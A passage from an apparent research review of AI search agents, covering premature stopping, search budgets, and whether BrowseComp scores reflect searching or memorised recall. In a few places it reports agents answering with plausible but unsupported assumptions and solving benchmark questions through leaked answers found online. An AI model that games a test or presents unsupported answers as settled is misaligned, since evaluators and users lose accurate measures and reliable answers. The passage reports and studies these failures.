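The same scoring applies to the untrained model, so the comparison is safer than the absolute figures. But training may also change how agents write queries. A search for an entire three-hop question will rarely return a sufficient result, while a search for a single hop often will. Simpler queries could therefore account for some of the fall from 63.1%, even if agents still stop before the last hop.

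### The 76.5% figure

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites SeekBench as finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. SeekBench does report 76.5% in its analysis of answer timing, but it gives 35.3% in its main results. It describes both figures as answering without sufficient evidence and does not explain what the larger one is a percentage of.

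The 76.5% figure cannot be an average of the four agents' rates, since the highest of these is 46.1%. It is also implausible as a share of only the trajectories that contained an answer. If 35.3% of all trajectories were 76.5% of the answered ones, agents would have answered in about 46% of trajectories. Trajectories with no answer score zero, so the answered ones would need an average F1 of around 80% to produce the agents' overall F1 scores of 36% to 40%. An average that high is implausible if three quarters of the answered trajectories lacked good evidence.

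The difference between the 35.3% and 76.5% figures remains unexplained. The 35.3% figure is better to use because it has a stated definition, a breakdown by agent and a matching figure for the untrained model. The 76.5% figure has no untrained baseline, so it cannot show whether training made agents stop earlier.

Liu and colleagues also observed early stopping themselves when they asked seven coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent did not inspect the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it stopped looking after finding the first plausible page to edit and left other affected pages out of date.

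These failures were not clearly related to trajectory length. An agent could stop investigating early and then spend many turns drafting and revising. The agents also put almost no extra effort into harder tasks, with rank correlations of about 0.03 between difficulty and effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that coarse training rewards may be partly responsible, but they did not test this, and their agents searched code repositories rather than the web.

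### Fewer searches after the evidence is found

SeekBench's agents are small, and many of its questions need only a search or two. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, lets us compare a much larger model's performance on harder questions before and after training. The researchers gave GLM 4.5 Air two rounds of reinforcement learning with outcome rewards and allowed it up to 200 steps per question. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs difficult questions with a fixed document collection and a list of the documents needed to answer each one.

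They then selected the 87 of the 230 questions on which all three versions of the model had retrieved every necessary document in both attempts.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average searches per attempt | 91 | 52 | 32 |
| Right answers (%) | 53 | 64 | 71 |
| Searches made after finding every document, in attempts with wrong answers | 134.0 | 95.6 | 56.5 |

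The agent did most of its searching after it already had all the documents, and training removed much of this searching while accuracy rose. This is evidence against the view that outcome rewards teach agents to search too much. It does not show that agents stop at the right time, because even the final version made an average of 56.5 further searches before giving a wrong answer.

This comparison also cannot reveal premature termination, because it excludes any question on which a version stopped before finding all the documents. Premature termination could appear only in the other 143 questions, for which *KARL* reports overall accuracy and some individual trajectories but no comparable count.

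In a separate classification of trajectories, the share labelled "Giving Up Early", in which the agent ends its search without substantial exploration, increased with training. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned a spurious correlation between short searches and right answers. Attempts that happen to find the key document quickly are usually short and right, while attempts that begin with poor queries are often long and wrong. A model that learns from such attempts could come to treat a short search as a reason to answer, even though the short attempts succeeded because they found the key document.

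### Commitment under uncertainty

One question in the *KARL* case studies set five conditions for the answer. The untrained model kept trying to verify all five and used up its 200 steps without answering. The trained agent found a candidate that met most of the conditions, could not verify the last, and answered anyway. It took 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another.

SeekBench's ideal rule would forbid an answer if the evidence never became sufficient, but it does not account for the effort of searching or the chance that the search will fail. A researcher who has confirmed four conditions and searched repeatedly for evidence of the fifth may reasonably give the best available answer.

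The stopping inequality, $p_{\text{now}} > f \, p_{\text{later}}$, allows for this. Suppose that after 57 steps the candidate has an 85% chance of being right, and more searching would raise this only to 88%, with a 5% risk of never finishing. Continuing would then give a 0.95 × 0.88, or about 84%, chance of a right answer, so the agent should answer now. After 7 steps, the candidate might have a 60% chance of being right, which more searching could raise to 85% with almost no risk of running out of steps. Answering then would be premature, even if the answer turned out to be right. These probabilities are invented, and the published trajectories do not include real ones. The researchers interpret the variation between attempts as a flexible policy that stops when further queries add little. The variation could also be inconsistency, since the question was the same both times.

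A trajectory can also be short even when the agent has retrieved enough evidence. On a question about sports statistics, the trained agent found the numbers it needed but kept searching for a page that gave the total. It stopped after 13 queries without answering. This is not premature termination as defined here, because the retrieved evidence supported an answer. More searching would have helped only if it had found a page with the total.

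In a clearer case of stopping early, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended its search after 25 steps and concluded that the required information was unavailable. The trained agent found the correct answer to the same question at step 155. Sonnet could not have predicted that a longer search would be worthwhile, but its unfinished search did not show that the information was unavailable.

### A false answer that ends the search

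An agent may also stop early because it has found something that looks like an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) isolates this effect by running agents on the same 100 tasks with and without one misleading document.

One task is to identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to combine directories, certificate records and delivery logs. Two separate sets of records, which the researchers call routes, both lead to Brindle Components. In the misleading version, the researchers keep all these records and add a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication.

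These are the results for GPT-5.4 in one run of each version:

| | Without the false document | With the false document |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 100 | 81 | 12 |
| Average searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Tasks on which it retrieved a complete route | 45 | 16 |

The agent could make up to 100 searches, so it did not stop because it ran out. It found at least one truthful record in every task, but it searched less once the false document was available. It switched to the false answer on 68 of the 81 tasks it had previously answered correctly, and it had retrieved a complete route in only 10 of those 68.

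An agent may have sufficient evidence even when it has not retrieved a complete route. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 gave 81 right answers but retrieved only 45 complete routes, so it must have reached at least 36 right answers without one. It may have combined records from both routes, or eliminated the other candidates.

The researchers therefore read three trajectories in detail. In one, the agent stopped before it had retrieved enough records to settle the question. In the other two, it had already retrieved records that contradicted the false answer but gave that answer anyway. Only the first is premature termination, and the researchers say three cases cannot show how common each pattern is. The fall in accuracy doesn't measure the rate of early stopping either, because it includes both kinds of failure and the tasks were designed to provoke them.

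#### Why a larger budget may not help

A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how a modest tendency to stop can cause many failures. Suppose that refuting a false claim takes $m$ stages, that the agent stops with probability $s$ before each search, and that each search completes the next stage with probability $p$. If there is no limit on searches, the chance that the agent refutes the claim before it stops is

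$$\left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s+(1-s)p}\right)^m$$

Suppose an agent must complete four stages of search and has a 20% chance of stopping before each search. If every search succeeds, the probability that it completes all four stages is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If only half of the searches succeed and the agent can retry after a failure, the probability falls to about 20%. A larger search budget does not help once the agent has stopped. Real agents do not stop with a constant probability, but the model shows why settling for a plausible answer does most harm when the correct one takes several steps to establish.

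GPT-5.4 could resolve most of these conflicts. With all the records and the false document in its context, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. When it had to search with the false document present, a general instruction to verify its answer and keep searching raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. A more specific warning not to trust summaries that directly state an answer raised it to 67, but that warning describes the trap the researchers had set.

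### Standards for stopping too early

To tell whether training teaches agents to stop early, we need to compare them with the same model before training. SeekBench's fall from 63.1% to 35.3% comes from this comparison and suggests that training reduces unsupported answers, at least on questions that agents cannot answer from memory. The same kind of comparison shows an increase in giving up early in *KARL* and a loss of abstention in *EchoSpec*, which both suggest that training encourages early stopping.

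The claim that trained agents still answer too soon in 35.3% of trajectories is based on comparing them with an ideal rule. This does not show that training caused the fault, since the untrained model broke the same rule more often. Search-R1 is described as overcautious mainly by comparison with other trained agents, which left fewer than 5% of questions unanswered after finding good evidence. Search-R1 and ASearcher both learned from rewards for the final answer alone, so something else must explain the difference between them. *DRNOISE* compares the same agent's behavior in two document collections, which shows what can end a search but not how the agent came to behave that way.

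## Whether more searching gives better answers

An agent that stops early might give better answers if developers made it keep searching. Counting the searches in its trajectories does not show whether it would, because whatever makes an agent search longer may also affect whether it is right.

Comparing the questions on which an agent searched more with those on which it searched less can make searching look harmful even when it helps, because the agent may search more on harder questions. In an invented example, an agent makes 3 searches on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then makes 12 searches on each of 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. If it had stopped after 3 searches on the hard questions, it might have got only 10 right. Jayadas and colleagues trained small agents whose accuracy peaked at two searches, and this result is difficult to interpret for the same reason.

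Comparisons between models can overstate the benefit of searching. A stronger model may search more and also read its results better, and making a weaker model search more would not improve its reading. The most informative experiments therefore keep the model and the questions the same and change only how much the agent searches.

### Opposite correlations between models

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. A language model graded each report against about 20 criteria written by experts, such as whether it gave a particular price or date. The paper counts each decision by the model as one iteration, which may involve several searches, opening a page or running code. Systems that used more iterations tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). GPT-5.6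 Sol averaged 86.2 iterations per task and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 and scored 37.1%.

Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between models do not isolate the effect of additional searches. Three model families in their results show why:

| Older and newer version | Iterations per task | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 11.0 and 22.3 | 37.1 and 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 | 12.1 and 39.0 | 41.9 and 56.1 |
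| Hy3 and Hy4 Preview | 31.0 and 40.0 | 38.9 and 49.7 |

Each newer version took more iterations and scored 11 to 14 points higher. But Hy4 Preview gained nearly as many points with 29% more iterations as Claude Opus 5 did with more than three times as many. The newer models had probably improved in other ways as well.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of almost the same size in the opposite direction. They gave six open-weight models the same search tools and tested them on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Models that used more search turns were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.77. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 74.1% with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate, at 38.0% with a median of 33. Some models send several queries in one turn, but the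 correlation is similar, at about −0.71, when the models are ranked by their average number of searches instead of turns.

The tasks help explain the difference. A report on an everyday task can earn credit for each new fact, so a long search may keep raising the score. A BrowseComp-Plus question has one short answer, and an agent can stop once it finds it, so many of the long searches are going badly. Neither correlation is precise, because one is based on only 12 systems and the other on six.

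What the agents found predicted their accuracy much better than how much they searched. Let $E(q)$ be the set of relevant documents for question $q$, and $C_K(q)$ the ones the agent has retrieved after $K$ searches. Cumulative recall is the average share retrieved over all $N$ questions:

$$\operatorname{Recall}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \frac{|C_K(q)|}{|E(q)|}$$

If an agent stops before search $K$, the calculation uses whatever it had found by then. These are the correlations with accuracy across the six models:

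| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cumulative recall after 25 searches | 0.99 |
| Share of opened pages that were relevant | 0.50 |
| Amount of text in the context at the end | 0.16 |
| Search turns (rank correlation) | −0.77 |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. Where agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. This may be because an agent stops once it has found the answer and tends to continue if it has not, so the difference does not show that extra searches caused the errors. The researchers favour this explanation and describe high search volume as a symptom of a failing trajectory.

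### Raising the limit on searches

Several experiments gave the same agent a larger search budget. In one of the clearest, *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent based on DeepSeek V4-Flash on networks of linked facts rather than the web, with limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tool calls. Accuracy rose sharply between 10 and 30 calls, then levelled off. With a limit of 10, the agent ran out of calls on 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in another, compared with only 3 and 11 when the limit was 30. The larger budget helped only while the limit was cutting searches short. Beyond that point, the agent averaged about 11 turns on one set and 13 on the other, and left the extra calls unused.

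Search agents show a similar ceiling. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B agents trained with four different methods. Allowing more turns in testing than in training improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Allowing fewer than eight turns hurt the Search-R1 and IGPO agents, which averaged about eight search turns when the limit was 32. It made little difference to the other two, which averaged only four.

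The same experiments varied the limit during training, which the ASearcher and Tencent projects did not test on its own. Higher training limits made three of the four methods worse, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Agents may need a higher limit to learn long searches, but raising the limit did not by itself make them better.

On easier questions, extra searches soon stop helping much. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found consistent gains up to about three searches on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and little after that. Improving the search tool could help more than adding searches. On HotpotQA, combining two retrieval methods and then re-ranking their results raised accuracy by an average of 9.29 points.

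A larger search budget does not always help on harder questions either. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of difficult questions about Korea, raising the limit from 10 to 20 calls lowered Gemma-4-31B-it's accuracy by 1.0 point and improved K-EXAONE-236B-A23B's by 4.0. Most models searched more when they failed than when they succeeded, often coming close to the limit. The exception, A.X-4.0, searched less when it failed, as an agent that stops too early would.

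*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) took completed runs with a limit of 100 calls and recalculated the results for smaller limits. Accuracy rose with the limit, and models set to high reasoning effort kept gaining beyond 50 calls. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment, because raising the limit in a recalculation can add finished answers but cannot make an agent abandon a correct one.

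All these tests show what happens when an agent is allowed to continue. Raising the limit does not help an agent that stops searching to answer before it reaches the limit, as Yang and colleagues found when they doubled the limit for Search-R1.

### Making an agent continue

Gao and colleagues set a minimum number of turns for their QwQ-32B agent, and accuracy rose as they raised the minimum. The model and its reward training stayed the same, so this is the most direct evidence that an agent can stop while further searching would still help. However, it comes from one agent, which had been trained for searches of up to 128 turns. In *DRNOISE*, the general instruction to keep searching also helped, but GPT-5.4 still failed most of the tasks.

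Forced searching can also do harm, because the agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that an agent is right on a share $a$ of questions when it stops. Continuing corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Accuracy improves only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,s$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent answers half of its questions correctly. Searching more corrects 20% of its wrong answers but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. For a second agent that is right 80% of the time, searching more corrects 10% of the wrong answers and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong, so accuracy falls by 2 points. Requiring the same minimum number of searches could therefore help a weak agent and hurt a strong one.

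Reasoning effort offers another way to make the same model search more. Rousseau and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at three effort settings on questions from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Instead of searching a real collection, each query went to a language model that wrote one document in reply. This let the researchers control whether documents were relevant, factually correct and from a source that looked trustworthy. Agents made far more searches at high effort than at low effort. With reliable documents, they gave the following shares of right answers:

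| | Low effort (%) | Medium effort (%) | High effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71 | 81 | 63 |

Medium effort improved both models, but high effort lost some or all of the gain. At high effort, GPT-5-mini used all 100 calls without answering in 32.0% of runs. It was right in about 93% of the rest, so most of its failures came from running out of calls. In the stopping inequality, more searching may have raised $p_{\text{later}}$ while lowering $f$. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of searching, because the effort setting also changes how much the model reasons about what it has read.

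GPT-based agents generally searched more when the documents were worse, especially at high effort, while most of the smaller specialized agents changed little. When every document was irrelevant, low-effort GPT agents tended to abstain and high-effort ones tended to search until they reached the limit. Search-R1 gave wrong answers in 79.2% of these runs, up from 19.5% with reliable documents. More searching could not have found the missing evidence, so abstaining was the better response for an agent that did not already know the answer.

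### Early evidence and a long tail

Liu, Zhu and colleagues analysed trajectories that help explain why larger budgets often achieve little. Depending on the model, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches found no new relevant document. About half of what the agents found in their first 25 searches came from the first five. After 25 searches, the share of questions on which an agent had found at least one sufficient document was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final level.

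Wrong trajectories were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones, but their last useful search came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later on average. Most of the extra length therefore came from searches at the end that found nothing new. In 48% to 64% of wrong trajectories, the agent never retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer. The researchers consider it rational to keep searching in these cases, since the agent still lacks the answer, but its queries keep missing the evidence.

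These figures are an imperfect measure of wasted effort. Each question has only about six relevant documents, so an agent that finds them quickly has few left to find. A search that rules out a wrong candidate or checks a date also counts as unproductive if it finds no new relevant document.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that agents limited to 20 searches would keep 86.3% to 92.4% of their right answers. They counted a right answer as kept if the agent had retrieved at least one sufficient document by its twentieth search, or had never retrieved one. They did not run the agents with this limit, and an agent might still have needed later documents to work out the answer, so a real limit could lose more right answers. A limit could also help an agent such as Tongyi DeepResearch, which ended 38.0% of its attempts without an answer, mostly because it had filled its context window.

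### Falling returns and missing facts

An agent can still lack enough evidence when further searching brings diminishing returns. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real people, teams and companies. One question is about players who transfer between Manchester United and Borussia Dortmund in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons. Because the events are fictional, an agent cannot recall them from its training.

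The researchers used a language model to help list the facts needed to answer each question. Another model acted as the search engine. It revealed a fact when the agent searched for that fact alone, and returned only vague or peripheral material when the agent combined several requests in one query. The researchers could therefore record exactly which facts an agent had found. Models given all the facts at the start answered 67% to 91% of questions correctly.

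The agents did much worse when they had to search. GPT-5 averaged 8.6 searches, found 19.2% of the facts and answered 33.2% of questions correctly. MindWatcher, a 32-billion-parameter search agent, averaged 8.7 searches, found 34.9% of the facts and answered 38.6% correctly. Both could take up to 32 turns. Some questions ask only which of two teams or companies comes out ahead, so an agent can be right without finding every fact.

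In the longer trajectories, the number of new facts per search fell quickly over the first three searches and then fluctuated. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 and MindWatcher tend to answer too early. These findings are compatible, because searches can find fewer new facts even when most of the necessary facts are still missing.

Suppose a question requires ten facts. An agent's first three searches find an average of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 new facts, and each later search finds 0.2. After eight searches, the agent has found an average of 2.2 facts. The eighth search finds less than half as many new facts as the first, but stopping there would be premature, because 24 more searches at the same rate would bring the total to 7.

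These figures are invented, and real returns may not hold steady for that long. MindWatcher found almost no new facts from its sixteenth search on. An agent in that position still lacks enough evidence, but repeating the same kind of query will not help. It needs a new approach or a reason to abstain.

MiniMax-m2.1 searched for longer, with more than 250 trajectories reaching 24 searches. It averaged 10.9 searches and found 28.3% of the facts, a smaller share than MindWatcher found with 8.7 searches. The share of its searches that found a necessary fact fell from about 23% at the first search to 13% over 28 searches.

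A further test gave the same models advice on breaking a question into simple queries:

| Model | Searches, without and with advice | Facts found (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.9 and 2.6 | 12.3 and 24.0 | 18.4 and 27.2 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 10.9 and 12.0 | 28.3 and 36.0 | 31.8 and 40.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.9 and 5.3 | 5.1 and 23.2 | 7.4 and 19.1 |

Tongyi DeepResearch found more than four times as many facts with about a third more searches, so most of its improvement must have come from better queries. The size of the effect may be specific to this test, because the advice matched the simulated search engine's rule for releasing facts. A real search engine can often return something useful for a broader query.

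### Searches in the wrong direction

Many failures begin with the choice of what to look for. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 problems from each of several benchmarks and had GPT-4.1 and human experts label the earliest stage at which each failed trajectory became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures occurred during exploration, before the agent had established a reliable direction. On GAIA, only about 6% did, and failures were more common when agents combined their evidence into an answer.

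Searching more in the same direction would not fix an exploration failure. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe a question about a state bird in which one clue mentioned a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 inferred that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to fit and gave the wrong bird after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and reached Idaho, the correct one, after 37 searches. On a different question, GLM 5.1 answered correctly after 37 searches, while Kimi K2.6 made 90 without settling on a promising candidate.

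Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off across BrowseComp. Agents succeeded most often when they both investigated specific candidates and switched between directions. The success rate was 25% for agents that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched, and 26% for those that switched often but mostly used vague queries.

Their method, HypoSearch, spends additional searches on several directions before the agent commits to one. When more than one direction seems plausible, a model proposes up to five hypotheses and a separate branch investigates each. Another step compares the evidence from the branches and either answers or proposes new hypotheses. The researchers tested Kimi-K25 on BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp, with and without these branches:

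| Search method | Tool calls per question | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | 42.1 | 58.3 |
| Branches on every question | 148.8 | 63.3 |
| Branches only when several directions seem plausible | 139.2 | 66.7 |

In this experiment, more searching with the same model went with better answers, but the method also changed how the agent organized its search and compared evidence. The published scores are consistent with a test of 60 questions, in which case the gain from 58.3% to 66.7% would be only five more correct answers. Branching on every question used more calls than branching selectively and did slightly worse, so the number of calls cannot fully explain the gain.

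Five independent attempts followed by a vote gave most of the improvement that HypoSearch did. On BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, Kimi-K25 scored 60.9% with one attempt, 70.6% with the vote and 71.6% with HypoSearch. Starting again can help an agent escape an early mistake, and voting filters out occasional errors. Neither makes any one attempt search longer, so the 9.7-point gain from voting does not show how well the agent would do by continuing a single search.

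## Whether BrowseComp scores measure searching or recall

Developers cite BrowseComp scores as evidence that their agents can search persistently, but an agent can also score well if its model learned the answers in training, or learned enough to guess them and check. Researchers have tried to separate searching from recall by taking away the search tools, deleting the evidence, or asking about events too recent to be in the training data.

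### Hard to find, easy to check

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers, and the question writers worked backwards from each answer to a set of clues. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, reproduces one question that asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*.

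Each clue fits many publications or people, so a single query is unlikely to find the title. An agent has to try one search approach after another, which is why researchers took the benchmark as a test of persistence. Once it has the title, it can easily check the clues by opening the publication and looking up its authors. Scoring is also easy, because a judge only compares a short answer with the reference.

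The same design rewards recall. Suppose finding the title takes 40 searches and checking it takes 3. An agent that remembers the publication can skip the first 40 searches, and it still gets full credit if it skips the check too.

### Scores above 90%

The best BrowseComp scores are now close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's leaderboard also records how developers ran each test, and LLM Reference lists a later score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, ran its own comparison.

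| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | One agent | 88.0 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Several agents | 93.3 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Four agents in parallel | 92.2 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | One agent, up to 10 million tokens | 90.8 |
| 11 August | Claude Opus 5 | OpenRouter's test, 25 search turns | 89.0 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 91.5 |
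| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Up to 500 steps | 92.1 |

The developers reported all of these figures themselves, except OpenRouter's. The figures describe a whole system, including its search tools, budget and handling of a full context window. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% with one method of clearing its context and 69.0% with another, a bigger gap than between most of the models in the table.

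Agents can also find the benchmark's answers online. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. In a version with several agents, Anthropic found 11 such cases. When it reran those questions with the leaks blocked, the agents still got 8 right. Such leaks seem to have had little effect on the overall score, at least where the developer looked for them.

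### How much agents know before they search

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study from Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, tested recall directly by giving six models the BrowseComp questions with and without tools. A question counted as solved if any of a model's four attempts was right, a measure called pass@4. Accuracy without tools is called closed-book accuracy.

| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
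|---|---|---|
| Solved without tools (%) | 44.5 | 20.4 |
| Gain from tools (percentage points) | 28.5 | 49.4 |
| Solved with tools (%) | 73.0 | 69.8 |

MiniMax's and DeepSeek's totals are only about three points apart, but tools account for 39% of MiniMax's total and 71% of DeepSeek's. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the two were about equally good at searching.

The raw gains exaggerate the difference between the two models, though. MiniMax could gain at most 55.5 points because it had already solved the other questions from memory, while DeepSeek could gain up to 79.6. If neither model lost any question it had solved without tools, MiniMax solved 51% of its remaining questions by searching and DeepSeek solved 62%. MiniMax's remaining questions may also have been harder, since it had already solved many of the easier ones from memory.

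Pass@4 also makes recall look more dependable than it is. A model with a 14% chance of guessing each answer correctly would solve about 45% of the questions in four independent attempts. MiniMax's 44.5% could therefore reflect firm knowledge of nearly half the answers, or occasional correct guesses across many more questions.

Chen and colleagues measured the closed-book accuracy of older models on 830 of the BrowseComp questions. GPT-5 answered 26.2% correctly and o3 19.5%, while the others stayed below 8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 and o3 on BrowseComp itself. *LiveBrowseComp* points out that a model could also score this well through broad world knowledge, without having seen the questions. A closed-book score cannot show which explanation is right.

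AREX-2's score on the leaderboard is harder to attribute to memory. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for the model, which has 27 billion parameters, in September 2026. Small models generally store fewer facts than large ones, and AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns on a question. Long searches probably account for much of its score, although a closed-book test of the same model would be needed to confirm this.

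### What changes when only the search engine changes

Searching on the live web makes it hard to tell why a score changed, because pages appear and disappear and search companies do not publish their ranking methods. Chen and colleagues therefore built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for the 830 questions.

The researchers gave o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that supported each clue and replacing inadequate evidence. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 gold documents that contain the answer, and about 76 distracting pages that the researchers collected by searching for parts of the question.

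Fixing the documents made it possible to keep the same agent and replace only its retriever, the part of a search engine that selects documents for a query. BM25 is an older retriever that matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

| Agent | Right without searching (%) | Right with BM25 (%) | Right with Qwen3 (%) | Searches with BM25 and Qwen3 |
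|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 and 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 and 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 and 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 10.0 and 9.0 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 and 1.7 |

The better retriever raised accuracy for every agent and slightly reduced the number of searches. An agent's memory is the same with either retriever, so the gain must have come from what it retrieved. BrowseComp was mostly a test of searching for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4, which could answer almost nothing from memory. More of GPT-5's score could have come from recall.

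Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, though each question had about six evidence documents. It got nine out of ten questions wrong even with the better retriever. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when it received all the evidence at the start, so most of its failures in the search test came from not having that evidence.

### Removing the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* used the same collection to test whether agents search to find answers or to confirm answers they already have in mind. It deleted all the evidence and gold documents from the search index and left the distracting ones. Agents could search as usual, but nothing they found would support the right answer.

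All six models did worse than they had without any tools, with average pass@4 falling from 26.1% to 6.2%. Kimi-K2.6 went from solving 25.5% of the questions to 2.3%, and MiniMax M2.5 from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper calls the underlying problem intrinsic knowledge dependence, meaning that the agent generates a hypothesis from memory, searches mainly to confirm it, and gets lost when it finds no confirmation.

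The paper argues that a robust agent would have kept its plausible answer when the search found nothing. But abstaining may have been the better response, although it scores zero, as a wrong answer does. If agents had ignored their search results and answered from memory, deleting the evidence would have changed their scores little. The large drop means that they usually did not give remembered answers they could not confirm, which is evidence that their right answers on the ordinary test depended partly on what they retrieved.

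The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. In later rounds, the share passed 60%.

Such queries are not always attempts to confirm a guess. Kimi K2.6 looked for a state bird by checking one American state after another. It could have supplied the states' names itself, but it was still searching systematically. More worryingly, agents used supporting evidence only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time after retrieving it. The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. This measure misses evidence that an agent returned to later, but the result still suggests that agents overlook much of what they find.

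### Questions about recent events

To reduce the role of memory, the same researchers wrote a benchmark of 335 questions, also called LiveBrowseComp. Every question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it. The facts come from regularly updated records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the researchers removed well-known events. Reviewers discarded a question if they could replace all its recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

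Closed-book accuracy fell below 2% for every model. With tools, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp under the same conditions. These scores are averages over four attempts, unlike the pass@4 figures. The paper's abstract describes drops of 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8.

If remembered answers caused the drop, models that remembered more should have fallen further. For six of the models, the paper also gives closed-book scores from the BrowseComp-Plus questions:

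| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 (%) | BrowseComp, average (%) | LiveBrowseComp, average (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

MiniMax and DeepSeek fit the explanation, since they were level on BrowseComp and MiniMax, which had the higher closed-book score, fell further. But GLM 5.1 fell slightly more than MiniMax with about half its closed-book score. GLM 5.1's drop of 34.1 points is also larger than its closed-book score, even though that score is pass@4, a generous measure of recall. Recalled answers can therefore explain only part of the drop.

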